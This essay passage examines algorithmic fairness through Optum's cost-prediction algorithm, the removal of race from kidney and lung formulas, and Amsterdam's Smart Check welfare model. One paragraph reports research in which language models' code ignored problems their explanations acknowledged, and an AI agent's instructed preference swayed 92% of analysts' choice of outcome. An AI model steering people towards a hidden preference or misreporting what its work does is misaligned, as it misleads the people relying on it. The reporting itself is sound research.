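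Suppose Anna, who is white, and Beth, who is Black, each have five chronic conditions, and full treatment costs $2,000 per condition per year. Anna gets all her treatment and costs $10,000. Beth works irregular shifts and has no car, so she gets 80% of hers and costs $8,000. The algorithm predicts both amounts perfectly, and the hospital offers a place to anyone with a predicted cost above $9,000. Only Anna gets a place. Beth would need a sixth condition to qualify, which would raise her cost to $9,600.

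Whether the algorithm has made a mistake depends on which outcome the auditor compares it with:

| Outcome | Anna (selected) | Beth (not selected) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost above $9,000 | True positive | True negative |
| Five or more conditions | True positive | False negative |

The first row has no errors, so every error rate is zero for both women. A more accurate model would not help Beth, because the cost predictions are already perfect. According to NBC News' *Racial bias found in widely used health care algorithm*, Optum, the company behind the algorithm, thanked the researchers for confirming that its model was "highly predictive of cost", as the company had intended.

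### Does the measurement capture the concept?

Social scientists have long worried about this kind of mistake, and Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought their methods to algorithmic fairness. A construct is a concept that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status or need for care. To measure it, people pick something observable and assume a relationship between the two. Construct validity is the degree to which the resulting measurement captures the concept. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects, five of which they bring to bear on scores like this one:

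| Aspect | Question | Cost as a measure of need |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the measurements look plausible? | Mostly, since sick people tend to cost more |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the concept, and only the concept? | No, because cost also reflects access to care |
| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up something else by accident? | Yes, equally ill Black and white patients have different costs |
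| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that are not part of the measure? | Poorly, since patients with equal predicted costs differ in health |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Black patients must be sicker to get the same help |

Predictive validity is easily confused with the usual test of a model on new data. That test checks only whether the model predicts the same recorded quantity for people outside its training data, so a cost model can pass it and still misjudge Beth's need for care.

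Jacobs and Wallach also discuss convergent validity, which is agreement with other measures of the same concept, and warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure gives false reassurance. Obermeyer and colleagues report that the Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost, so a hospital could have read that comparison carefully and still missed the problem.

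An organisation needs to examine the target before it chooses a fairness formula, because the target determines whose prediction counts as an error. The formula needs the same examination. Jacobs and Wallach argue that fairness is itself a construct whose meaning people dispute. On their account, the two sides in the COMPAS debate had different ideas of fairness, rather than different ways of measuring the same idea, and the mathematics hid this choice of values from the people it affected.

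The right fairness formula depends on how a score will be used, as well as on what it predicts. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a later guide for health organisations, requires a care management score to mean the same level of need in every group, because places are scarce and giving one to a patient who does not need it deprives somebody else. For triage in an emergency department, it gives more weight to false negatives, because a patient with a critical condition should not be left waiting, whereas a quick initial assessment uses few resources and staff can then move on to another patient.

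### Changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues used the hospital's data to train three models that differed only in their target. They then looked at the patients each model placed above the 97th percentile.

| Target | Black share of top group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
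| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The choice of target affected who was in the top group much more than it affected how well the models performed. But a hospital that wants to find its most expensive patients does somewhat worse with the chronic conditions model.

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, without changing the inputs or training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This test used existing records, and the manufacturer had not yet put an improved version into use when the study appeared, so the reduction is not evidence that any patient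 received better care.

The hospital's doctors corrected very little of the algorithm's bias, even though they had more information about their patients than the algorithm did. Among patients who actually enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have produced 29.2%.

### What has happened since

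Regulators in New York told Optum to stop using the algorithm or provide evidence against the study, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Another vendor, Milliman (2020), applied the study's definition of bias to two of its own diagnosis-based scores and found no indication of bias. This is mildly encouraging, although Milliman had an interest in the result. The researchers behind the playbook worked with several insurers and hospitals and found mismatched targets elsewhere too. For example, a clinic may want to predict who will choose to skip an appointment, but its records of missed appointments also include people who could not get there.

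It is harder to say how common adequate checks have become. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,400 hospitals, 65% used predictive models, and 79% of those used them to find high-risk outpatients. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that only 44% of the hospitals with models had checked them for bias on their own data. Even that figure may overstate how many checked adequately, since a bias check that accepted cost as the target would have passed Optum's algorithm. Work on improving cost models also continues. *Healthcare cost prediction for heterogeneous patient profiles using deep learning models* (2025) aims to address disparities in care by making accuracy more equal across patient groups, but Optum's algorithm already predicted cost with similar accuracy across groups.

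Poor targets persist partly because people work with the data they have. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), based on interviews with 15 data scientists in education and health care, describes how they build targets from existing data and balance validity against practical constraints. A method called AEquity could make it easier to choose among candidate targets, though someone still has to think of a good one. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025), its developers report that it could identify the least biased of three targets (total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions) with a sample of only 1,024 patients.

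Analysts increasingly ask language models to write their predictive models. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested whether language models detect a bad target in a related problem called decision dependency. Suppose Beth did join the programme last year, and a nurse helped her control her diabetes. Her good results now make patients like her look as though they need little help. The hospital wants to know how she would have done without the programme, but the record shows how she did with it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a dangerous example, in which a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because doctors had treated them aggressively.

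A common remedy is to train the model only on patients who did not get the extra help. This works if the data include everything that influenced both enrolment and later health, and if some patients of every relevant kind went without the help. Zhang and Coston asked 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic for code in three settings, one of them health care. Without guidance, none of the older models' health-care responses handled the problem, and only 2% of the newer models' did. In another 40% of the newer models' responses, the explanation acknowledged the problem but the code did not deal with it. When given a fairly simple description of the intervention and its purpose, the newer models handled the problem almost every time. Analysts may not supply this correction themselves. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that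 their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favour.

### Need is harder to record, and people disagree about it

Cost is a convenient target because every insurer records it in the same unit. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes targets that nobody can observe, such as all the crimes a person has committed, from those that someone could measure but usually doesn't, such as a detailed assessment of health needs. Assessing every patient this way would take a lot of staff time, so developers use diagnoses instead.

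Diagnoses have some of the same faults as cost. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) notes that recorded diagnoses can reflect a clinician's judgement and a shortage of resources as well as disease. If no doctor has tested Beth for diabetes, her file lists four conditions instead of five, and a model that predicts chronic conditions will underestimate her need too. The true gap in health between Black and white patients with the same score may therefore be larger than the study found. Obermeyer and colleagues' playbook recommends comparing several measures for this reason. It also describes an organisation that trained a model on patients with blood sugar results, used it to find untested patients who were probably at high risk, and planned to send them home testing kits.

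With better records, someone would still have to decide what "need" means. A count of conditions gives arthritis the same weight as heart failure. A care coordinator may do little for a gravely ill patient but help someone with early diabetes a great deal, so a programme for the neediest patients could select different people from one for those who would benefit most. Cost is also a legitimate target for some purposes. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) points out that actuaries use projected spending to set prices and reserves, and Obermeyer and colleagues thought the manufacturer's choice of cost reasonable in one respect, because the programme was partly meant to save money.

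Similar disagreements arise over payments to private Medicare insurers, which are also based on past spending. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) describes a study of 4.3 million beneficiaries that tested ways of adjusting the payment formula so that payments for certain racial and ethnic groups met "fair spending" targets. Setting such targets requires a judgement about how much insurers should have spent on these groups, because past claims show only how much they did spend.

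## Kidney and lung tests: what followed when race was removed from the formula

Optum's cost-prediction algorithm did not use race, yet Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. Two older medical formulas explicitly used race, and American medicine has been removing it from both in recent years. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a wider shift, in which more and more hospitals and branches of medicine are giving up tools that adjust for race. Researchers can use this shift to test fairness through unawareness (leaving the protected trait out) by running both versions of a formula on the same patients to see who changes category.

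### What the race terms did

The first formula estimates the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood, in millilitres per minute, scaled to a standard body size. A value below 60 usually indicates chronic kidney disease. Measuring GFR directly is laborious, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove. The more creatinine remains in the blood, the lower the estimate.

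*Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* recounts earlier studies in which Black participants had, on average, more creatinine in their blood than other participants with the same measured GFR. An equation without race would therefore have made Black patients' kidneys look worse than they were. The designers of two widely used equations added a multiplier for Black patients, 1.159 in one and 1.210 in the other, according to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026).

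The second formula interprets lung tests. A patient blows into a machine that records the total volume of air (the forced vital capacity, or FVC) and the volume in the first second (FEV1). Doctors compare these volumes with those expected of a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Reference equations published in 2012 also used race, because healthy Black and Asian people in the data had smaller lung volumes on average. The practice has an ugly past, since nineteenth-century writers cited supposed deficiencies in Black people's lungs to justify slavery. A race-neutral set of equations, published in 2022, amounts to a weighted average of the older norms for each racial group.

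A 72-year-old Black woman on the lung-transplant list could blow out 1.96 litres, which was 75% of the expected volume under the older equations. Under the race-neutral equations, the same 1.96 litres is 65% of the expected volume.

### One blood test, two estimates

People with advanced kidney disease in the United States can start to accumulate waiting time for a transplant once their GFR falls to about 20, according to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*. Take two men aged 50, one white and one Black, who both have a creatinine level of 3.6 milligrams per decilitre. For men with a level above 0.9, the 2009 equation is

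GFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black,

and the 2021 equation that replaced it is

GFR = 142 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age.

Here creatinine ÷ 0.9 is 4, so the 2009 equation gives the white man 141 × 0.187 × 0.704 = 18.6. The Black man's estimate is 1.159 times that. The 2021 equation gives both men 142 × 0.189 × 0.733 = 19.7.

| | White man | Black man |
|---|---|---|
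| GFR, 2009 equation | 18.6 | 21.5 |
| GFR, 2021 equation | 19.7 | 19.7 |
| Creatinine level needed to reach a GFR of 20, 2009 equation | 3.39 | 3.83 |
| Creatinine level needed to reach a GFR of 20, 2021 equation | 3.56 | 3.56 |

Under the old equation, the white man could already collect waiting time, but the Black man could not until his creatinine rose to 3.83. Both men qualify under the new equation.

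The white man's estimate has gone up slightly. This makes no difference to him, but a similar rise matters for people with milder disease. A 50-year-old white man with a creatinine level of 1.4 sees his estimate rise from 58 to 61, which takes him above the cutoff of 60 and into the healthy range. A Black man of the same age with the same result sees his fall from 67 to 61, which is still in the healthy range.

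The designers of the 2021 equation removed the race multiplier and re-estimated the other constants. Deleting the multiplier alone would have given both men in the table a result of 18.6. Both options ignore race, so both satisfy the definition, but their effects are quite different. *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* explains that deletion alone underestimates Black adults' GFR by more than re-estimation does. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* calculated that deletion would put 981,038 more Black adults below a GFR of 60, raising the share from 5.8% to 10.4%. European laboratory medicine still uses something close to deletion, since its professional federation, as *CYSTATIN C* reports, supports the 2009 equation without separate values for Black patients.

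### Ignoring race or being equally accurate

The main alternative to unawareness is equal accuracy, which requires the estimate to match measured GFR equally well in each group. It is related to calibration, since an estimate of 20 should mean the same kidney function whoever the patient is.

Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, argues for keeping race in the formula because the race-based formulas led to the same treatment recommendations for Black and non-Black patients with the same measured GFR. Treatment should depend on how well the kidneys work, and creatinine is only indirect evidence of that. If the same creatinine level indicates different kidney function in two groups, a formula that ignores the difference will be systematically wrong about at least one of them. The car insurer that overcharged people for preferring red cars made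 the same kind of mistake.

Defenders of the formula without race reply that race is a poor stand-in for whatever causes the difference in creatinine. "Black" covers recent immigrants from Africa and the Caribbean as well as people whose families have lived in the United States for centuries. In some lung laboratories, technicians infer a patient's race when the patient has not reported it, according to *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation*. The 2009 kidney equation gives no obviously correct estimate for someone with one Black parent and one white parent, and the result changes by 16% depending on whether the patient is recorded as Black.

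The objection to using race is deeper for lung tests because it concerns what counts as normal. Nobody disputes how much air the patient blew. If the "healthy" Black people in the reference data had more undetected lung disease, perhaps because they had breathed dirtier air, a lower norm for Black patients counts that damage as normal. Checking the equation against more people selected in the same way would then make the flawed equation look accurate.

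For kidneys, researchers can at least compare the estimates with direct measurements. Inker and colleagues, who developed the 2021 equation, found that the old one overestimated GFR by a median of 3.7 points in Black participants and 0.5 in others. Their new equation underestimated it by 3.6 points in Black participants and overestimated it by 3.9 in others. The difference between the groups grew from about 3 points to more than 7, a fairly large step backwards by the standard of equal accuracy. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* reviews this work alongside that of Hsu and colleagues, who were more critical. They found that removing race introduced a systematic misclassification that persisted when they accounted for other influences on creatinine.

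But in Inker's data, the typical error for Black patients stayed about the same size and changed direction, so their kidneys now look a little worse than they are instead of a little better. That helps a patient who wants an early place on a transplant list, but can harm one who needs a full dose of a drug that doctors restrict in kidney disease. Neither definition takes these effects into account.

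A better measurement could satisfy both definitions. Laboratories can estimate GFR from cystatin C, another substance in the blood, and both research teams found it promising because the accuracy of those estimates did not depend on race. The test is relatively expensive and less widely available, but it seems preferable to either creatinine equation where hospitals can afford it.

### What changed for kidney patients

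The largest group to change category was white and other non-Black adults, 5.51 million of whom would no longer count as having chronic kidney disease, according to a projection Williams cites. *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations* separately estimates that 26.9 million Americans have the disease under the 2021 equation, down from 29.6 million. Some of the non-Black adults who were reclassified never needed the diagnosis, but others may have lost a useful warning, since the new equation tends to overestimate their GFR.

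For Black patients, a lower estimate can lead to earlier referral to a specialist, insurance coverage for education about the disease and earlier access to the transplant list. *Development and validation of a race-agnostic computable phenotype for kidney health* lists both these benefits and possible drawbacks. The same lower estimate might stop someone from donating a kidney to a relative, or rule out a scan because the drug used for imaging is unsafe in advanced kidney disease.

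The effect on medication depends heavily on the drug and on how race is removed from the equation. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes a simulation based on 340 Black patients in early-stage cancer trials. Removing the race term increased the number who would be ineligible for a drug or need an adjusted dose by 61% to 163%, depending on which of ten drugs they were taking. The simulation used the 2009 equation with the race term deleted, so these figures probably overstate the effect of the 2021 version. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* tested the 2021 equation on Black patients at a diabetes centre, and the share ineligible for the common drug metformin rose only from 8.02% to 8.36%.

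Doctors may also make much the same decisions as before. Marika Cusick and colleagues examined the records of more than 547,000 patients at Stanford's health system from 2019 to 2023 and found no change in how often doctors referred Black patients to kidney specialists. Stanford HAI's *The Complexities of Race Adjustment in Health Algorithms* (2024) summarises the study. In Stanford Health Policy's *Removing Race Adjustment in Chronic Kidney Disease Care*, Cusick pointed out that doctors do not base these decisions on the estimate alone.

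The old equations also remain in use. *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026), in which a panel of clinicians described how their health systems made the switch, notes that adoption has been uneven. Many drug decisions still rely on an older formula based on body weight, and in June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations urged pharmacists to replace it with the race-free estimate. Some of the effects on dosing may therefore be still to come. Earlier research cited in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026) found that language models often used the race-based equations to answer questions about estimating GFR.

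### Giving waiting time back

Changing the equation does not help patients whom the old one has already delayed. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for American transplants, addressed those delays separately. *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) reports that the network banned race-based estimates for its purposes in July 2022, and in January 2023 ordered every kidney transplant programme to search its waiting list for Black candidates whom the old estimates had held back and to request corrections within a year.

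According to SRTR (2024), the registry that analyses American transplant data, the programme needs documents showing that a candidate's GFR was above 20 with the race term and would have been 20 or below without it. The network then backdates the candidate's waiting time to the date of that result. The 50-year-old Black man in the table would qualify, because his estimate is 21.5 with the race term and 19.7 without it.

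Only candidates recorded as Black on the waiting list are eligible, so the remedy for the race-based formula also depends on race. It probably had to, because the race term had delayed only Black patients. If the network had stopped recording race when it removed race from the equation, it could not have identified those patients.

Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published the main study of the results in March 2026. As HCPLive reports, they analysed 181,314 candidates, 56,344 of them Black. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received corrections, gaining a median of 1.7 years each and 51,061 years in total. Using an interrupted time series, the researchers fitted a trend to the period before the policy and looked for a jump when it started. Transplants jumped by 5.3 per 1,000 listings among Black candidates and did not change significantly among all other candidates.

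This is good evidence that the correction worked, though weaker than a randomised trial, because anything else that helped Black candidates in early 2023 would look the same in the data. After the jump, the transplant rate for Black candidates fell by 0.10 per 1,000 listings each month. The rate for everyone else fell equally fast, which suggests that the decline had a cause other than the correction. Other candidates did not measurably lose out, which is also reassuring. Although the policy took no waiting time from them, kidneys are scarce, and moving one person up a queue normally moves someone else down.

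The correction missed many people whom it was meant to help. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 eligible Black patients at one hospital:

| Outcome | Patients |
|---|---|
| Received waiting time | 109 |
| Lacked the required laboratory records | 104 |
| Already had a transplant | 26 |
| Removed from the list | 26 |
| Died | 9 |

Patients whose care was irregular before their kidneys failed seem the least likely to have old blood tests on file, and they may well be the people the health system had served worst. The network has since tightened its rules, with updated requirements for programmes from September 2025 (OPTN, *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*, 2025). Poff says these include a written procedure for searching for records and a duty for each programme to tell every candidate whether it found any. The network had also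 chosen in advance what to monitor, including deaths on the waiting list, listings before dialysis and the number of transplants (OPTN, 2024).

### Who gained and who lost from the new lung equations

Lung results are used in many more kinds of decisions than kidney estimates. Researchers applied the 2012 and 2022 equations to the same lung tests from a national health survey and scaled the results to the American population. They projected that 12.5 million people could gain or lose a finding of impaired breathing. The table gives the projections for the severity of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), for jobs and for compensation. Its last column counts everyone who changes category, including people who move between two mild or two severe grades.

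| | Black Americans | White Americans | All who change category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or severe COPD | 428,000 more | 1.10 million fewer | 2.05 million |
| Moderate or severe work-related impairment | 638,000 more | 938,000 fewer | 8.16 million |
| Lung function too low for firefighting | 754,000 more | 1.27 million fewer | 2.28 million |
| Veterans' disability payments per year | $1.10 billion more | $0.52 billion less | 413,000 |

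The same lower percentage could thus give a Black veteran with damaged lungs thousands of dollars more each year and disqualify a Black applicant from a firefighting job. One person could experience both effects. A worker whose FVC falls from 75% to 65% of the expected volume moves into a more serious class of impairment, which can raise compensation, but also drops below the 70% that firefighters need. Most of the 754,000 will never apply to be firefighters, so the number who lose work must be far smaller.

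Removing race from the lung equations barely changed their overall accuracy, but it shifted error rates in different directions for different groups. The researchers checked how well each set of equations distinguished people who had breathing symptoms, went into hospital, developed lung disease or died from people who did not. They used the C statistic, the probability that a random person with the outcome has a worse lung result than a random person without it. The C statistics for the two sets differed by at most about 0.01. At the usual cut-off, the race-neutral equations generally had a lower false negative rate and a higher false positive rate for Black patients. The reverse was true for white and Hispanic patients.

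Whether removing race from the formula benefits a Black patient depends on what the doctor does with the result. In one experiment, surgeons who saw race-neutral results were less likely to recommend surgery to remove a Black patient's lung cancer. Forgoing surgery could spare a frail patient dangerous complications, but it could also deny a stronger patient a cure.

Studies of hospital patients have found shifts in the same direction. In *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, the number of Black patients classified as having restricted lungs rose by nearly 40%. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations* found fewer normal results among Black patients at a hospital laboratory and more among white and Hispanic patients. Both studies reinterpreted existing tests, so they show how classifications changed but not whether anyone's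 health improved.

Khazanchi and colleagues argued in 2025 that people should also have a remedy if the old equations understated their lung damage, because they may have received too little disability or workers' compensation. Mass General Brigham's *Efforts Underway to End Race Based Lung Function Assessments* reports this proposal and says that its own hospitals and those of the University of California, San Francisco, have adopted the race-neutral equations. Recalculating an old result requires only the volumes in litres and the patient's age, sex and height, but the old test may be hard to find, as it was in the kidney programmes.

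## Amsterdam's welfare model: a carefully chosen definition that failed in live use

Designers removed race from the kidney and lung formulas. Amsterdam also kept protected traits out of Smart Check, its model for screening welfare applications, but treated that as only a first step. The city chose a formal definition of fairness, tested the model against it, corrected the model and tested it again on live applications. It also let journalists examine the results, so what went wrong is unusually well documented.

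### What the city wanted to build

The city began designing Smart Check in 2019. The national childcare benefits scandal soon gave Dutch officials a strong reason to be careful. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the government used an algorithm to build risk profiles and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. Most were migrants or the children of migrants, and the whole government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

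In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads every welfare application and can send suspicious ones to the investigations department. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The Smart Check model was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening. According to Lighthouse Reports, the city wanted to investigate fewer applicants but reject a higher share of those it investigated, without bias against vulnerable groups. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought the model could keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

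The training data covered about 3,400 past investigations, each labelled "investigation-worthy" or not. The model used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcode. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised a score. Any application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

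### The Participation Council's objection

The city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved the plan. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives, did not approve it. The Council first heard about the plan in autumn 2021, and its comments persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and to leave out age. But after six months it stopped taking part, and in March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It argued that using the algorithm was "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

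Suppose 1,000 people apply and 30 of them are committing fraud. Caseworkers flagged about 7% of people, or 70 here. Even if those 70 included all 30 fraudsters, the other 40 would be investigated without having committed fraud. Smart Check was also meant to detect serious mistakes, so some of those 40 investigations might still find one. Equal error rates would spread the pointless investigations evenly, but the Council thought the city should not run such a system at all, whatever its error rates.

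The city also appealed to proportionality, but in a different sense. In the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check, it argues that a better model would lead to fewer unnecessary investigations than caseworkers' judgments did. This is a reasonable reply, since a caseworker was already reading every application, but it holds only if the model does reduce investigations. It also does not address one welfare advocate's concern that officials would hide behind the technology and errors would become harder to correct.

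Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole Council would have supported the idea, because its members were so afraid of another scandal. Their distrust may have been fairly typical among the people the system would affect. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which people who do not receive benefits overestimated how much recipients trust AI, even when the researchers rewarded realistic guesses. A hypothetical right of appeal raised recipients' trust only slightly.

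The City of Amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* present the Council's "valuable input" as an example of citizen participation. They mention that the city eventually discontinued the algorithm, but not that the Council had asked it to.

### Why the city chose equal false positive shares

The city decided that the false positive share, the chance that any applicant faces a pointless investigation, should be the same in every group. It preferred this to equal false discovery rates, which would have made a flag equally reliable in every group. The city thought the false discovery rate mainly measured how efficient the predictions were, and that the harm came from investigating people without cause.

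Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants. The city investigates 500 people in the first group, 200 of them wrongly, and 100 people in the second, 40 of them wrongly. The false discovery rate is 40% in both groups, but the false positive share is 20% in the first and 4% in the second. Members of the first group are therefore five times as likely to have an investigator go through their bank statements for no reason.

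The City of Amsterdam's handbook for developers contains a decision tree that can lead to the same choice. Developers first decide whether they care more about who is selected or who suffers from errors. If they choose errors, they consider whether they trust the labels, whether the system punishes or helps people, and whose risk they want to equalise. If the system is punitive and they want to protect everyone, including people who did something wrong, the tree leads to the false positive share.

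But the city's own handbook directs developers who do not trust the labels to counterfactual fairness instead. Lighthouse Reports notes that the city admitted its labelling was open to subjective interpretation, so on a strict reading the handbook pointed towards a different definition.

### The same model can look biased against either group

Before using the model on anyone, the city tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the files it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

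| Measure | Dutch | Not Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% | Not Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% | Not Dutch |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% | Not Dutch |

The journalists could not see individual records because of European privacy law, so they wrote tests that the city ran on the real data. The city could not exactly reproduce all of its earlier results, which is a reason to be cautious about small differences, but most gaps in this table are large.

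The figures also reveal the base rates. The false positive share and the false positive rate differ only in their denominators, so dividing the share by the rate gives the fraction of the group with nothing wrong:

- For Dutch applicants, 13.70 ÷ 25.86 = 0.530, so the base rate is 47.0%.
- For non-Dutch applicants, 17.68 ÷ 43.88 = 0.403, so the base rate is 59.7%.

Both base rates are far above the 7% that caseworkers normally flagged, so this sample probably contained many more problem files than ordinary applications do. The rates also depend on investigators' judgements, so the gap of nearly 13 points could reflect real differences in people's applications, or investigators being more ready to find fault with applicants who are not Dutch.

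With these base rates, equal false positive shares would still leave honest non-Dutch applicants more likely to be wrongly flagged. If the share were 14% in both groups, the model would flag 26% of honest Dutch applicants and 35% of honest non-Dutch applicants. The difference would be much smaller among ordinary applicants, most of whom have presumably done nothing wrong. With base rates of 5% and 8%, for example, and the same 14% share, the model would flag 14.7% and 15.2% of honest applicants.

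The original model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Unusually, the city measured its caseworkers in the same way and found the opposite pattern. They were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### How the city corrected the model

The team expected the city to cancel the project unless they could correct the bias, so they tried reweighting. This technique changes how much each past case counts during training but leaves the inputs and labels alone. In a standard version, the analyst works out how many cases of each kind there would be if the label were unrelated to nationality, and divides that by the actual number. Suppose the data contain 500 people with a Western nationality and 500 with a non-Western one:

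| | Actual cases | Cases if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 200 | 250 | 1.25 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 300 | 250 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 300 | 250 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 200 | 250 | 1.25 |

The analyst then retrains the model with these weights, so that half of each group counts as investigation-worthy. The numbers are invented, but the city adjusted the weights of the same four kinds of case in the same directions.

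Nationality is not an input, so reweighting can only work through the other inputs. For instance, if non-Western applicants tended to have more addresses on file, the original model might have learned to treat many addresses as a warning sign, partly because of that association. Reweighting would weaken that association, but it would also change the scores of everyone with many addresses, whatever their nationality.

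The correction worked by the city's chosen definition. Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share, and the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants disappeared. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

However, the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially, partly because flags on Dutch applicants were already less reliable in the original figures. Equalising the false positive shares meant dropping doubtful flags on non-Dutch applicants, adding doubtful flags on Dutch applicants, or both. Either change tends to widen the gap.

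The city did not try to correct the bias against men, which remained. Full-time parents were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting widened this gap. The city did not notice, because its bias analysis did not include whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned about a similar problem. He wrote that reweighting might help migrants overall, but the model could still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes.

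### Does closing one gap always widen another?

Lighthouse Reports says the growing gap in false discovery rates was mathematically guaranteed, and compares fairness to a game of whack-a-mole in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. This goes further than the impossibility results from the COMPAS debate, which show only that certain measures cannot all be equal at once when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect. If all the measures are unequal to begin with, it may be possible to improve several without making any worse.

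The city's own figures provide a counterexample. Suppose a clerk takes the original model's flags on non-Dutch applicants and throws away one in five at random:

| Measure | Dutch | Not Dutch, original | Not Dutch, after discarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% | 14.1% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | 35.1% |
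| False negative rate | 55.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |

Four of the gaps shrink and none grows. The false discovery rate stays the same, because a random fifth of the flags contains the same share of mistaken ones as the full set.

This would be a bad policy, because it treats people differently by nationality and misses about seven more problem cases per 100 non-Dutch applicants. But it shows that the side effects depend on how an organisation closes a gap. The theorem does not cover parents either. If the city had measured the gap for parents, it could have looked for a correction that narrowed both gaps, although it might not have found one.

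### The pilot

In 2023 the city used the corrected model on live applications. The published accounts disagree about when this happened and what caseworkers did:

| Account | Dates | Role of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Pulitzer Center | City planned to start in March | A human reviewed the same applications |
| Lighthouse Reports | June to August | The model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening |
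| Algorithm Register | April to July | Enforcement staff checked the applications the model flagged |

The dates may differ partly because a planned start slipped. The disagreement about staff is more important, because the city could compare the model directly with caseworkers only if they independently screened the same files. If the model replaced them, as Lighthouse Reports says, the city could compare it only with caseworkers' results from another period, when the applications may have been different.

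The register may explain the confusion. Enforcement staff reviewed only the applications the model flagged, checking whether each one deserved an investigation. Other staff could refer an unflagged application for investigation. If this is how the pilot worked, the city had no systematic check for applications the model missed.

The city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model. It had hoped for fewer investigations and more rejections, but the model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding applications that warranted investigation. The model's bias was also the reverse of the original version's, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than other applicants.

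### Why the results changed

The increase in investigations is the easiest part to explain. More than half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, while caseworkers flagged about 7% of cases in practice. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low for live use.

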